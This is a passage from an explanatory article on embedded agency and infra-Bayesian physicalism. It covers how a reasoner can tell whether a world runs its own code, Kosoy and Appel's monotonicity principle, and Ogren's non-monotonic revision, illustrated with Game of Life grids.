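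Another critic argued that an agent can treat its destruction as a state of the world in which it can never again achieve its goals. He added that people start out as intuitive dualists, yet learn that drugs and injuries affect their minds. An agent in Life could likewise watch gliders destroy other machines. But it could conclude that a glider could destroy it too only if it recognised itself as one of those machines and could represent the end of its inputs, as distinct from a long run of zeros. People evidently manage this, so the critic is right that an agent can start out as a dualist and still learn that it can be destroyed. We don't know whether an agent whose hypotheses are all about its next input could do the same.

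Solomonoff's method also has a problem with self-knowledge. It considers all programs, which no computer can do, so a perfect Solomonoff reasoner could not exist inside any of the worlds it considers. A real reasoner in a grid is far smaller than the grid and can't hold a complete model of it.

### Asking what a world computes

Kosoy and Appel proposed a different approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021. Its hypotheses describe the world from outside and don't specify where the reasoner is. The reasoner knows its own source code and asks whether the world runs that code, and with which inputs. Kosoy explains the idea in an interview, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022).

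Part of the motive is a flaw in bridges that appears when someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. The robot might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd, because the laws would need a special clause about one camera. In a Life grid, that clause would need the camera's 60-bit address. But a hypothesis with a bridge already contains the address and can reuse it, so the absurd hypothesis is only a few bits longer than the sensible one. If hypotheses contain no address, the clause has to include all 60 bits.

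To decide whether a world runs a program, the reasoner imagines that the program had a different output and checks whether the world would look different. Take a program that outputs 0 or 1. Let $\phi_0(x)$ be the probability that the world is in state $x$ if the output is 0, and $\phi_1(x)$ the probability if it is 1. The difference between the two distributions is

$$d = \tfrac12 \sum_x \big|\phi_0(x) - \phi_1(x)\big|,$$

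and the probability that the world does not run the program is at most $1 - d$. Suppose a machine in the grid runs the program and makes a certain cell live if the output is 1 and dead if it is 0. The two distributions don't overlap, so $d = 1$ and the world certainly runs the program. If noise flips the cell 10% of the time, $d$ is 0.8, and the probability that the program isn't running is at most 20%. If nothing in the grid depends on the output, $d$ is 0 and the reasoner has no evidence that the program is running.

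The reasoner applies this test to itself. Its source code takes a history of experiences and returns an action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the reasoner asks whether the hypothesized world would differ if its code, given a red room, raised the left hand instead of the right. If so, that world runs the code with that input, and the hypothesis predicts the experience.

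Neither of Cai's original hypotheses would pass, because under both A and B the centre tile stays black and never acts, so the grid would look the same whatever Cai's code returned. Cai would have to conclude that it exists in neither world and look for a richer one. That seems right, since a single tile with three shades couldn't carry out Cai's reasoning.

For the test to work, the reasoner must be uncertain about the outputs of programs, including its own. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory deals with this uncertainty. The reasoner uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. Using a set also lets it leave unspecified the parts of the world it is too small to model.

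The number of copies has no effect in this theory. All that matters is whether a world runs the code with a given history, so a thousand machines running it count no more than one. Kosoy defends this because she sees no principled place to draw the line between one copy and two. Two servers in separate rooms seem to be two copies, but it is less clear what to say if they stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. The theory avoids the odd result that worlds with many copies get extra weight, but it also loses the simple answer for a reasoner whose copies are about to have different experiences. If some will see a red room and others a green one, the theory only implies that the world runs the code with both inputs.

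A large enough random Life grid contains, at step 0, machines with detailed memories of a past that never happened. A reasoner that took such machines into account could never trust its own memory, so it could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold a reasoner responsible for its action after a given history only if the world also ran its code on every earlier part of that history.

The reasoner's goals also have to concern computations. Kosoy and Appel describe an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Life. The agent counts a glider wherever the world runs the computation that produces it, so a glider on a laptop is as good as one in a universe made of Life cells. Kosoy acknowledges that some people may object to this, while others may find it liberating because it no longer matters whether we live in a simulation.

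The bridge may still be hard to specify. A hypothesis has to connect physical states with the outputs of programs, and Filan asked Kosoy how much work it takes to specify this connection. She answered that the reasoner starts out open to every possible connection and uses experience to narrow them down. In a fully specified Life grid, the connection follows mathematically, so it needs no extra bits, but working it out could take as much computation as running the grid.

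### The monotonicity objection

In the original theory, a reasoner can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations. For example, each apparent cell of a grid might be a large machine with other programs inside it, as in the patterns that recreate Life within Life. The reasoner prepares for the worst case, in which the program always runs, so it gains nothing by wanting a program not to run. Its goals must therefore obey what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse.

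Suppose an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Under the principle, no outcome can be worse for it than experiencing neither room, and none can be better than experiencing both, even if it hates green. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome. An agent that cares about others can't prefer an empty world to one full of suffering. Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so the theory doesn't describe human values. Kosoy calls the principle "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. She and Appel considered several responses, including that people aren't perfect physicalists and that we should accept the odd consequences. They were not sure which was right.

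*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the principle with a new definition, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics. Roughly, the old definition allows every set of running programs that includes at least what the physical world requires, while the new one starts from the smallest such sets. If nothing in a grid depends on a program's output, the reasoner can now conclude that the program isn't running, and it can prefer that the program stay that way. The definition covers many kinds of worlds, and one of Ogren's examples is the set of all possible histories of a two-state automaton on a finite grid with opposite edges joined.

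Under the new definition, a more specific hypothesis can add to the set of programs that might be running, whereas under the old one it could only narrow that set. Suppose a world has one physical state and a program has two possible outputs. A reasoner that knows nothing about how the two are connected concludes that the program isn't running. If it then adopts the more specific hypothesis that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. This is awkward because further information has overturned a confident conclusion that rested only on ignorance.

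Neither version comes with a proof that a reasoner using it would learn which world it is in. Kosoy expects such proofs to be possible when the reasoner can distinguish the candidate worlds with an experiment that sacrifices little, as Cai could by waiting for one more glance. Ogren describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap.
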